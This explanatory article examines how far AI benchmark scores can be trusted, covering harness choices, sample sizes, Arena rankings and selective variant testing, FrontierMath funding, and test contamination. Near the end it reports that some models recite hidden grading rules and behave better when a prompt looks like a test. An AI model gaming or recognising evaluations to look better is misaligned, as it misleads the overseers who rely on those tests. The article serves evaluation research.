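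The tester also has to state the procedure in detail. A model that plays a game or operates a computer needs a harness, the software that shows it what is happening, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The ARC Prize foundation tested Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The standard harness leaves the model to choose what to write down for later use. The other retains the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

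OpenAI had already complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew long. OpenAI changed both settings, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize wants to test every developer's model through the same minimal interface, and OpenAI wants to test with the settings its customers use. But comparing scores across the two harnesses is a mistake. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's figure came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW also made this mistake but was able to correct it because ARC Prize had published and labelled both results.

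Somebody other than the developer has to run the test, and readers need to know who pays the tester. The tester should also publish the model's outputs, the code, or both. Outsiders can mark the answers again if they have the outputs, and can repeat the whole test if they have the code and the questions.

Astra's launch post made the model's hallucination rate, meaning how often it makes things up, very hard to check. The post gave the rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the method in OpenAI's report on the model and couldn't find even the number of test items. On 500 items, the two rates would mean 21 errors and 10. On 50, they would mean two errors and one, a difference too small to be meaningful.

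### How many questions are enough?

The confidence intervals for a model that scores 83 out of 100 and a rival that scores 87 overlap heavily. To find out how many questions would separate them, a tester has to choose two error rates. By the usual standards, the test should wrongly announce a difference between equally good models only 5% of the time (the significance level), and should detect a real difference 80% of the time (the power). If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of questions for each model is approximately

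$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. For 83% and 87%, the bracket is 0.1411 + 0.1131 = 0.2542, and the squared difference is 0.0016. The answer is about 1,250 independent questions per model.

With 100 questions per model, the test would detect the four-point gap only about 12% of the time. That many questions can distinguish a score of 83% from one of about 95%, but not from one much closer. Distinguishing 83% from 85% would take about 5,300 questions.

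A tester can compare two models with fewer questions by giving both the same ones and publishing the result for each question, not just the total score. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then don't affect the comparison. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of the questions, with the better model alone correct on 7% and the other alone correct on 3%. About 490 questions are then enough to detect the gap.

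Repeating the same questions is much less useful than adding new ones. Repetition averages out the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in the choice of questions. Luck in the answers can still be large. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, and eight different problems across the two.

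### Three kinds of leaderboard

HELM, Stanford's benchmark collection, uses fixed questions that are mostly public. Its main contribution was to give every model the same tests. When Stanford introduced it in 2022, the average model had results for only about 18% of HELM's core scenarios, and developers often reported scores on tests that had none in common. Outsiders can use the published outputs and scripts to check nearly everything, including whether a particular question was marked fairly. The weakness is contamination, since developers can see the questions too.

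Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions, because its visitors write their own prompts before they vote. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use for sports. Each AI model *i* gets a strength π<sub>*i*</sub>, and the probability that it beats model *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

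A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points on that scale wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 15 points wins about 52%.

Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation on the released votes but have to trust Arena about the rest. The votes measure whether visitors like an answer. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, often because the winning answer was impressive but wrong. Surge sells human-made training data, so it has an interest in saying that casual voters are unreliable. Still, a high Arena score is much better evidence that people like a model's answers than that the answers are true.

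Artificial Analysis buys or borrows access to models and runs many tests itself. It publishes the weight of each test in its Intelligence Index, the number of questions and repeats, the temperature and many of the prompts. An outsider can rerun tests whose tasks are public, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0. But it labels four of the index's nine tests as using private datasets, and those four carry half the weight.

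| | HELM | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Fixed, mostly public | New ones from visitors | Fixed, partly private |
| Who judges | Scoring scripts, in general | Visitors | Programs and AI judges |
| Also published | Prompts, outputs, scripts | Ranking code, some votes | Weights, settings, many prompts |
| An outsider can | Re-mark the answers or rerun the test | Recompute scores from released votes | Rerun the public tests |
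| An outsider must trust | That models did not train on the questions | The unreleased votes and private results | The scores on private tests |

Some of the tests in the Intelligence Index are small. One physics test has only 40 problems, though each model attempts each problem five times. The company's own business test has 91 tasks, but they come from only four invented projects, and tasks that share files are not fully independent. From repeated runs of some models, the company estimates that the whole index is uncertain by less than one point either way, but this covers only chance variation in the models' answers. The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty, which a rough calculation puts at about three points either way if a model solves about half the tasks in each test. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all models face the same tasks, but a one-point lead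 is still not a good reason to buy a model.

The choice of tests can matter even more. OpenAI's Astra scored 61 on the index at launch, level with Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, TNW reported. The next day, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2 of the index. It added two tests, dropped one that had become too easy and gave more weight to private questions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said would prevent gaming. Version 4.3 followed within days and changed two more tests. By September 9, Astra was six points ahead of Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 at 53.

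Some readers suspected that the company had rushed the changes because a tie between Astra and its predecessor looked silly. The company said the changes were early parts of a planned version 5. The published list of changes lets readers see why the rankings changed. The episode also shows that an index can't be used to settle which model is "the most intelligent". It is better for checking narrower claims, such as a score on Terminal-Bench, where the tasks and settings are known.

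### Llama 4: a score from a different model

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download, and advertised a very high score on LMArena. The score came from an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked around 32nd. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) recounts that Meta admitted the model it had promoted was different from the one it gave developers.

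The experimental version's style probably explains much of this. Surge AI reproduces an example in which somebody asked it what time it was, and it replied with several bullet points, bold text and emojis but no simple answer. Voters did prefer this version, but Meta's customers could not have it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged the results.

LMArena could make this check because the weights had been released, so it could run the same model that others had downloaded. With a closed model, an outsider can only buy access and has to trust that the developer serves the same version to everyone.

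### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take researchers hours or days each to solve. Epoch AI built it and keeps nearly all of the problems private. When OpenAI unveiled o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25%, while other models scored less than 2%. The public then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch not to reveal this until the day of the unveiling, and that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

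In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, though The Decoder reported that this agreement was only verbal.

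Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) compares this with the 25% OpenAI reported earlier. With a few hundred problems, a gap of 15 points is far too large to be chance. The tests most likely used different versions of the model. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from internal runs that used a lot of computing power, and it later described the released model as tuned for speed. The 25% may well have been accurate, but customers could learn little from it about the product they could buy four months later.

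This was a good check in most respects. Epoch tested the product on sale with its own procedure and published a result that embarrassed its funder. But other outsiders could not repeat the check because they had neither the problems nor the answers.

They also could not tell how many of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Version 2 followed on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. The benchmark now has 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, the hardest level. Twelve problems are public. Epoch also publishes its prompt, its code, and logs of models attempting the public problems, so outsiders can inspect the procedure but not most of the questions.

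Scores from before June 2026, including both of o3's, therefore come from a different and partly broken test. Current scores are also close to the maximum. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the company's model scored 98% on Tier 4, which means it missed about one problem. The same post put the FrontierMath score of a rival's model, Fable 5.1, at 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%, so developers' figures for rivals' models also need outside checks.

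OpenAI's access still affects how to interpret its own score. Before the revision, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. An evaluator could report scores for the two groups separately. If Astra solves nearly all of the problems that OpenAI has never seen, OpenAI's access can't explain Astra's success on them. If the results are more mixed, 20 problems are too few for a precise answer, since a score of 10 out of 20 has a 95% interval from about 30% to 70%.

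### The best of 27 entries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Arena's rankings were fair. They combined records of two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under false names.

Meta had 27 such private entries in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for models that handle images was included. The researchers found no private entries from academic groups. Developers did not have to publish the results of their private tests, so they could enter many variants and publish only the highest score.

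This raises scores even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of a model whose true score is 1,300. Because a limited number of people voted, each measured score is typically off by about 10 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 10). The highest of ten random errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the published score will be about 1,315, a gain of 15 points from luck. The average gain is about 6 points with two entries, 20 with 27, and 22 with 50, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

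Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a typical error of roughly 11 points, close to the example above. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

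The researchers' simulation is weaker evidence. In one place they write that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures are well above what random error of 10 points would produce. The size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose.

Most of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The team disclosed this and explained that the project began when Cohere noticed that its model was getting fewer battles than its rivals' models.

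### The operators' reply

Arena disputed much of this. It estimated that private testing raises a model's score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was noise.

That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the selection effect turns ordinary noise into a higher published score. Arena's figure of 11 points is what the calculation above gives for 50 entries with a typical error of 5 points. The two sides agree on the principle, and much of their dispute is about how large the errors are when a developer makes its choice.

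New votes reduce the bias that comes from choosing the top-scoring entry. Suppose the winning entry gained 15 points by luck on its first 1,000 votes. Votes that arrive after the developer has chosen don't have this bias, so after 3,000 more of them the excess falls to about 4 points. The excess matters most in the first days after a launch, when journalists write about the ranking.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also objects that variants of a model can really differ in quality, and that helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the developer then releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do with Llama 4, and if other customers want what Arena voters prefer.

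The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one had been unclear. Nor could anyone have learned from the policy that Meta had 27 entries or how the other 26 scored. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, also thought that Arena had not addressed the complaint about cherry-picking.

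### Who gets the voting data?

Each battle sends a visitor's prompt to two models, and a developer that serves its own model can keep every prompt it receives. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Private entries also bring in extra data. When the researchers went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

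Arena objected to the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the total and put the figure at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues used 8.8% for fully open-source models and counted open-weight models separately. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The prompts are useful because people repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. They then compared the answers with those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, using an AI judge:

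| Training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly. Developers can evidently make a model better at Arena's kind of question without making it better in general. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the 112% increase does not apply to its leaderboard. That is fair, and a real Arena score would probably rise much less. But ArenaHard was designed to predict Arena rankings, so some of the benefit would probably remain when people do the judging.

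### What Arena's new rules fixed

Arena has changed its rules several times since then, and a repeat of the Llama 4 case is now much less likely. The LMArena policy of September 2025 required only that a listed model be publicly available. By April 2026, Arena also accepted models shortly before their release, on stricter terms. The developer must confirm in writing that the early version is identical to the one it will release, and release it within two weeks. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days, which gives outsiders time to run their own tests.

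Retired models now appear on a public list. This addresses another complaint from Singh and colleagues, that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can no longer stop the test or keep the score from being published.

The rules on how often each model appears have also improved, but they are still vague. In September 2025, high-scoring models got more battles. Under the newest rules, Arena typically gives every public model the same chance of appearing, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Outsiders can't tell how large those adjustments are. The newest rules also drop a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Such a prompt could have made a model behave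 differently on Arena than it does for customers.

Arena has only partly fixed selective publication. Developers may still test several unreleased variants under false names, withdraw them and receive the results in private. The rules set no fixed limit on how many variants they may test, although Singh and colleagues had suggested three at a time. Arena also gives these developers the conversations from their private tests, so a company with many variants still collects more data than a company with one.

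Arena mainly protects against lucky scores by marking a released model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes. In 2025 it promised to require 2,000 new votes for developers that tested more than ten variants, but its current rules don't specify a number. They also don't require Arena to discard the votes that the developer used to pick its winner. If Arena ranked released models on new votes alone, the lucky 15 points in the earlier example would disappear.

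Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every private variant permanently. Developers will resist that, since it would reveal unfinished products. Arena could take a smaller step and print, next to each new score, the number of variants the developer had tested. Readers could then estimate how much of a ten-point lead might be luck.

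## Does keeping the questions private make scores more trustworthy?

Keeping the questions private protects a score against contamination, but against little else. The value of that protection depends on how much contamination raises scores. In experiments and audits from 2026, exposure to test questions had no measurable effect on some scores and added ten points or more to others. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions, so they have to trust whoever wrote them. For a test that people use to rank models, keeping the questions private is usually still worthwhile if the owner publishes nearly everything else.

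### How test questions get into training data

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and researchers who build a benchmark usually put it on the web. The program that collects the pages may simply download the file. Blocking that one file doesn't help much, because people copy the questions into blog posts, lecture notes, forums and other datasets. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran a web search for each of 513 questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test. For 13.8% of them, the results contained a good part of the question's wording along with the right answer. (This doesn't prove that any model trained on those pages.)

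Training data can contain inexact copies of test questions, such as translations or versions reworded for a quiz. Developers also train models on exercises that other models wrote, and a model that has learned a benchmark can write exercises very much like it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also lists fragments of solutions and online discussions among these sources. Some developers include test questions in training data on purpose. Even a question that has never been on the web reaches the developer when a tester sends it to a closed model, because the developer can log what its servers receive.

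Developers try to filter test questions out of training data, mostly by searching for matching text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for 50 matching characters. Such filters miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much they miss. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the public training data for the model Olmo 3, looking for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ from a test question in wording but teach a model everything it needs to solve it. An AI judge checked the candidates.

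Researchers found duplicates for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed about 11% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. One of the MBPP problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model that learned it from somebody's code has learned a bit of programming. Another discovery is harder to excuse. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, were in the data for one stage of Olmo's training, word for word. The Olmo team had filtered its data and was reporting scores on that benchmark. (It has since fixed the mistake.)

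### How much does exposure raise a score?

The best-known early measurement is GSM1k, from 2024. Its makers wrote new school mathematics problems that closely imitated GSM8K, a popular public test, and gave both sets to the same models. As Cruz and Aji recount, accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families. Such a comparison depends on the new questions being exactly as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee.

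Divyansh Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided the problem by controlling the exposure. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in. Nothing in a task indicates which value is right, because an arbitrary private list decides it. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, and will be right about 25% of the time. Singh then gave two copies of the same model some extra training. One copy saw the answers to half of the tasks, and the other copy saw the answers to the rest. Every task therefore has one model that saw its answer and one that didn't, and the effect of exposure is the average difference between them:

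$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\text{accuracy}_i^{\text{exposed}} - \text{accuracy}_i^{\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

Singh did this with two models and two kinds of task. The effect ranged from 3.2 percentage points, for Mistral 7B on database queries, to 10.7 points, for Gemma 4 31B on the same queries. Rewording the tasks made almost no difference. When Singh also changed their structure, the gain was still 2.8 to 5.6 points.

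These gains are modest, considering that each answer appeared 64 times in the extra training. They also vary with the model, the task and the training settings, so nobody can use them to correct a published score. But the experiment shows that exposure alone can raise a score, and that rewording a question doesn't always remove the advantage.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, when they trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the questions and solutions from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Scores hardly changed with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to nearly the maximum at around 100. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to about zero. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect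 of the copies.

The two results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had at most 344 million parameters and could not do the mathematics, so they could only reproduce a memorised solution word by word. Singh's reworded tasks kept the label that pointed to the answer, so the model could still use it. A frontier model is probably more like Singh's models in this respect, since it can connect a reworded question with text it was trained on.

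Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether the advantage extends to questions left out of training. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. In a more realistic experiment, only 4 in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates, roughly the rate they had estimated for real data. Accuracy on the half left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is weak evidence because Olmo scored close to chance on it. The researchers also found nothing like MuSR in Olmo's real training data, so the experiment shows only how contamination could affect a MuSR score.

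If an evaluator publishes half of a benchmark and withholds the other half, a developer who trains a model on the public half may raise its score on the private half without improving its general reasoning. A private test set is safer if nothing very similar is public.

### A model that recites the exam

The most dramatic evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers four "base" models, meaning models that their developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt. One model even reproduced a typing error from the original. The researchers then rescored 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question as wrong:

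| Base model | Recited share of HumanEval, a coding test | Average score | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, drops from first place to last. That is very strong evidence that Baidu trained it on the test questions, but it doesn't show that the training inflated its score by 16.6 points, because marking a recited question wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it otherwise. The published numbers allow a fairer check using only the questions that ERNIE did not recite. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, it recited 85.4% of the questions. It got 98.6% of the whole test right, and about 97% of the questions it didn't recite. On GSM8K, it got 91% of the whole test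 right, and about 86% of the questions it didn't recite. On HumanEval, it solved all of the few problems it hadn't recited.

By this measure, the inflation is a few points at most. The check would miss any questions that ERNIE trained on but didn't recite, and its score on those would be inflated too. Nobody can work out ERNIE's real ability from these numbers, which is the best argument for testing it on questions it can't have seen.

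### When the inflation is negligible

Contamination often makes no practical difference. None of the four base models recited a complete question from HellaSwag, PIQA or MATH-500, all of which are public. *GIM* (2026) describes a benchmark with a public part and a private part. Scores on the two parts had a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and no model did noticeably better on the public part. This rules out extensive recitation of particular questions, but not the kind of gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found, which would raise scores on both parts.

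Models may still be ranked correctly when their scores are inflated. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares original questions with paraphrases on 47 public models and finds that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts. This makes sense if most developers collect much the same web pages. A buyer can then still use a public leaderboard to compare models, unless one developer has trained on far more test material than its rivals, as Baidu apparently did. A regulator can't use it to check whether a model has reached a particular level of ability, because the scores are inflated.

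Comparing scores on original and reworded questions can also mislead. Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions so that they referred to things indirectly, and the average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points. But the indirect questions may simply be harder, and GPT-4o, which wrote them, was the only model whose score did not fall. The comparison can also miss an advantage from exposure, since Singh found that such an advantage can survive rewording. More auditors should measure how much of the effect their methods can detect, as *CleanScore* (2026) did for its own audit of this kind by deliberately contaminating four models.

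Small tests also make it hard to detect a gap between public and private scores. If a model scores 80% on public questions and 75% on private ones, an evaluator needs about 1,100 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many private test sets are much smaller.

### Why would hiding questions change what developers do?

Much contamination is accidental, but a developer can also study a public test and train for it. Truong and colleagues review several models from economics and computer science in which one party designs a test and another decides where to put its effort. In most of these models, some secrecy is better than none.

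In a 2020 model by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, people can spend money to look better to a scoring rule without being better. The most efficient rule, judged by both its accuracy and the money people waste on gaming it, has to include some randomness. A hidden set of questions that changes between tests has the same effect, because the developer can't tell which questions will come up, so tuning for particular ones is a poor use of its money.

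Another model, published in 2018 by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, concerns hidden weights. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between coding and medicine, and each unit adds one point to the score in that subject. If the developer knows that coding counts for 90% of the final mark, it will put everything into coding and get 9. Now suppose the evaluator tosses a coin after the developer has finished to decide which subject gets the 90% weight. Putting all ten units into coding will then earn either 9 or 1, while putting five into each subject will earn 5 either way. Both average 5, so a developer that dislikes risk will divide its effort and produce a more balanced AI model.

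The argument fails if the developer doesn't mind risk, because it then has no reason to divide its effort. A startup that needs one spectacular result to attract investors may well prefer the gamble. Ederer and colleagues' result also requires the developer to know more than the evaluator about which subject it finds easier. If the evaluator knew this too, it could choose public weights accordingly.

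Other assumptions fail in ways that are more familiar from AI testing:

- The questions may stay the same for too long. A developer that submits many versions of a model can see which changes raised the score, and several developers can pool what they learn. One of the models in the review finds that this benefits some groups more than others, because they have different information to share. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, reduces the problem by giving contestants feedback on one set of questions and ranking them on another.
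- Developers may guess wrongly what a secret test measures. If they believe that a medical test is mostly about the names of drugs, they will train for that, and the secrecy will have made their models worse. A 2021 model calls this kind of loss the "price of opacity". It can make a hidden rule less accurate than a public one if the evaluator doesn't know what people believe about it.
- Training for the test may be real improvement, as with neglected languages. Secrecy then only hides useful information.

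A secret rule also differs from one that doesn't exist yet. An evaluator can announce that there will be a pass mark for safety and set it later. Using a 1998 model, Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston found that leaving such terms open is often best if the evaluator can't verify everything it cares about. If a pass mark already exists but is secret, developers will try to work out what it is.

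All these models assume an honest evaluator. They are useful for thinking about developers' incentives, but they don't cover the incentives of whoever owns the test.

### What outsiders lose

Answer keys contain mistakes, and outsiders can't find them in a test they can't see. In 2025, researchers corrected the public GSM8K test and called the result GSM8K-Platinum. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. Scoring software can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used public program gave the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, and they helped its developers fix it. FrontierMath's problems are nearly all private, so everyone had to wait for its owner to review them.

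The test's owner may also have a financial interest in the result. Scale AI sells training data to developers and ranks their models on SEAL, its collection of private tests. Even if nobody leaks a question, the same experts might write training exercises for a client and questions for the test. The exercises may then resemble the questions and prepare the client's model for them. Truong and colleagues raise this concern about SEAL, without evidence that it has affected any score. The MuSR experiment suggests that it could, because practice on similar questions raised scores on questions the model had never seen.

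Outside testers in general face similar conflicts. In September 2026, six AI companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between such evaluators and the companies. Governments that buy tests from the same firms don't avoid the problem. In October, Scale published results from DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI, the US government's testing unit. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have never seen. Scale has held back the data for that sensible reason, but it also has developers among its customers, and the government will use its test to judge developers.

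Private questions don't stay private by themselves, either. A student who takes the SAT may remember a few questions afterwards. A closed model's developer receives every question in full each time somebody runs the test. It doesn't receive the answer key, but it can pay experts to write the answers. One remedy that Burkert and colleagues mention is to demand a guarantee that the provider won't train on the questions, but this works only if the provider agrees and keeps its word. SEAL excludes models that may have seen its questions before. Truong and colleagues conclude that an owner has to keep replacing the questions or limit how often any model sees them. (Secure enclaves could let an evaluator test a model without showing its developer the questions.)

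Hiding test material from a model during the test achieves nothing once that material is public. Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, checks an agent's work against rules that the agent isn't shown. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, while the older Kimi K3 did so on only 1. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact ranges that the hidden test allows for all four voices. A musician could roughly guess those ranges, so the comparison with the older model is better evidence that the newer one had seen the rules than any single example.

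Models also increasingly treat prompts as possible tests, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Keeping test material private prevents a model from recognising a particular question, but a new question can still look like a test, so evaluators also need tasks that resemble ordinary use.

### Private questions with a public design

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. They develop the idea using several existing tests, three of which hide their questions.

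The College Board studies how well SAT scores predict university grades and reports results for different demographic groups, and outside specialists review how individual questions perform. Few AI benchmarks have anything comparable. The developers of a private coding benchmark could, for example, publish a study of whether high-scoring models save programmers time. Buyers would learn more from this than from a few sample questions.

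NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test has kept its images secret for many years, often even after an evaluation ends. Any company can submit an algorithm, and NIST tests all submissions on the same images under the same conditions. It publishes how often each algorithm matches two different people by mistake and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. In 2019 it also reported how these errors vary with race, age and sex. Companies accept the results largely because NIST doesn't sell face recognition or training data.

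SEAL follows NIST's example in using secret questions and expert authors, but Scale has published less about them. Truong and colleagues praise the company for explaining its methods, yet they rate the openness of SEAL's design as only "low–moderate" because outsiders learn a test's broad subject but few specifics. At the time of their comparison, outside review of SEAL was still only planned.

Publishing a test's design while keeping its questions private is a good minimum. It lets readers see what a score is meant to measure, with very little downside for the owner. But readers can't tell from the design whether the answer key is wrong or a question resembles a client's training data, so someone independent has to check the questions. NIST's reputation partly makes up for the lack of such a check in face recognition, but a company that sells data to the developers it ranks can't rely on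 reputation in the same way.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST is now trying something similar for AI models in general. NIST (2026) published the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on July 24. Participation is voluntary. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit a model, which NIST tests on all the datasets it suits. A hospital could use this to compare several models on its own scans without showing the scans to any developer.

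NIST keeps the datasets. Developers hand over the model, so the questions shouldn't have to pass through their servers, which would remove the largest source of leaks in most private tests. But handing over the model may discourage the companies with the most valuable models from taking part, since they rarely let a copy leave their own computers.

NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that gives the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each named model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, it will also identify the organisation that submitted the model and publish a general analysis at least once a year. The programme began with three tests, all of which ask a model to interpret images:

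- In the quantum test, the model looks at 641 measurements of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons, and estimates the probability that each shows one dot, two or none.
- In the genome test, it decides in 10,000 cases whether a list of genetic variants is correct.
- In the public safety test, it decides in 3,000 cases whether three frames from a video show an emergency or similar event.

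So far there is very little to compare. By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST doesn't name. Its mean squared error on the quantum test was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.30. On the genome test, its average error rate was 0.56, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.57. This rate gives equal weight to false alarms and misses. If it is a plain average, as its name suggests, tossing a coin would score 0.5, slightly better than the example model. On the public safety test, the model had a detection cost of 0.07, with a wide interval from 0.03 to 0.10.

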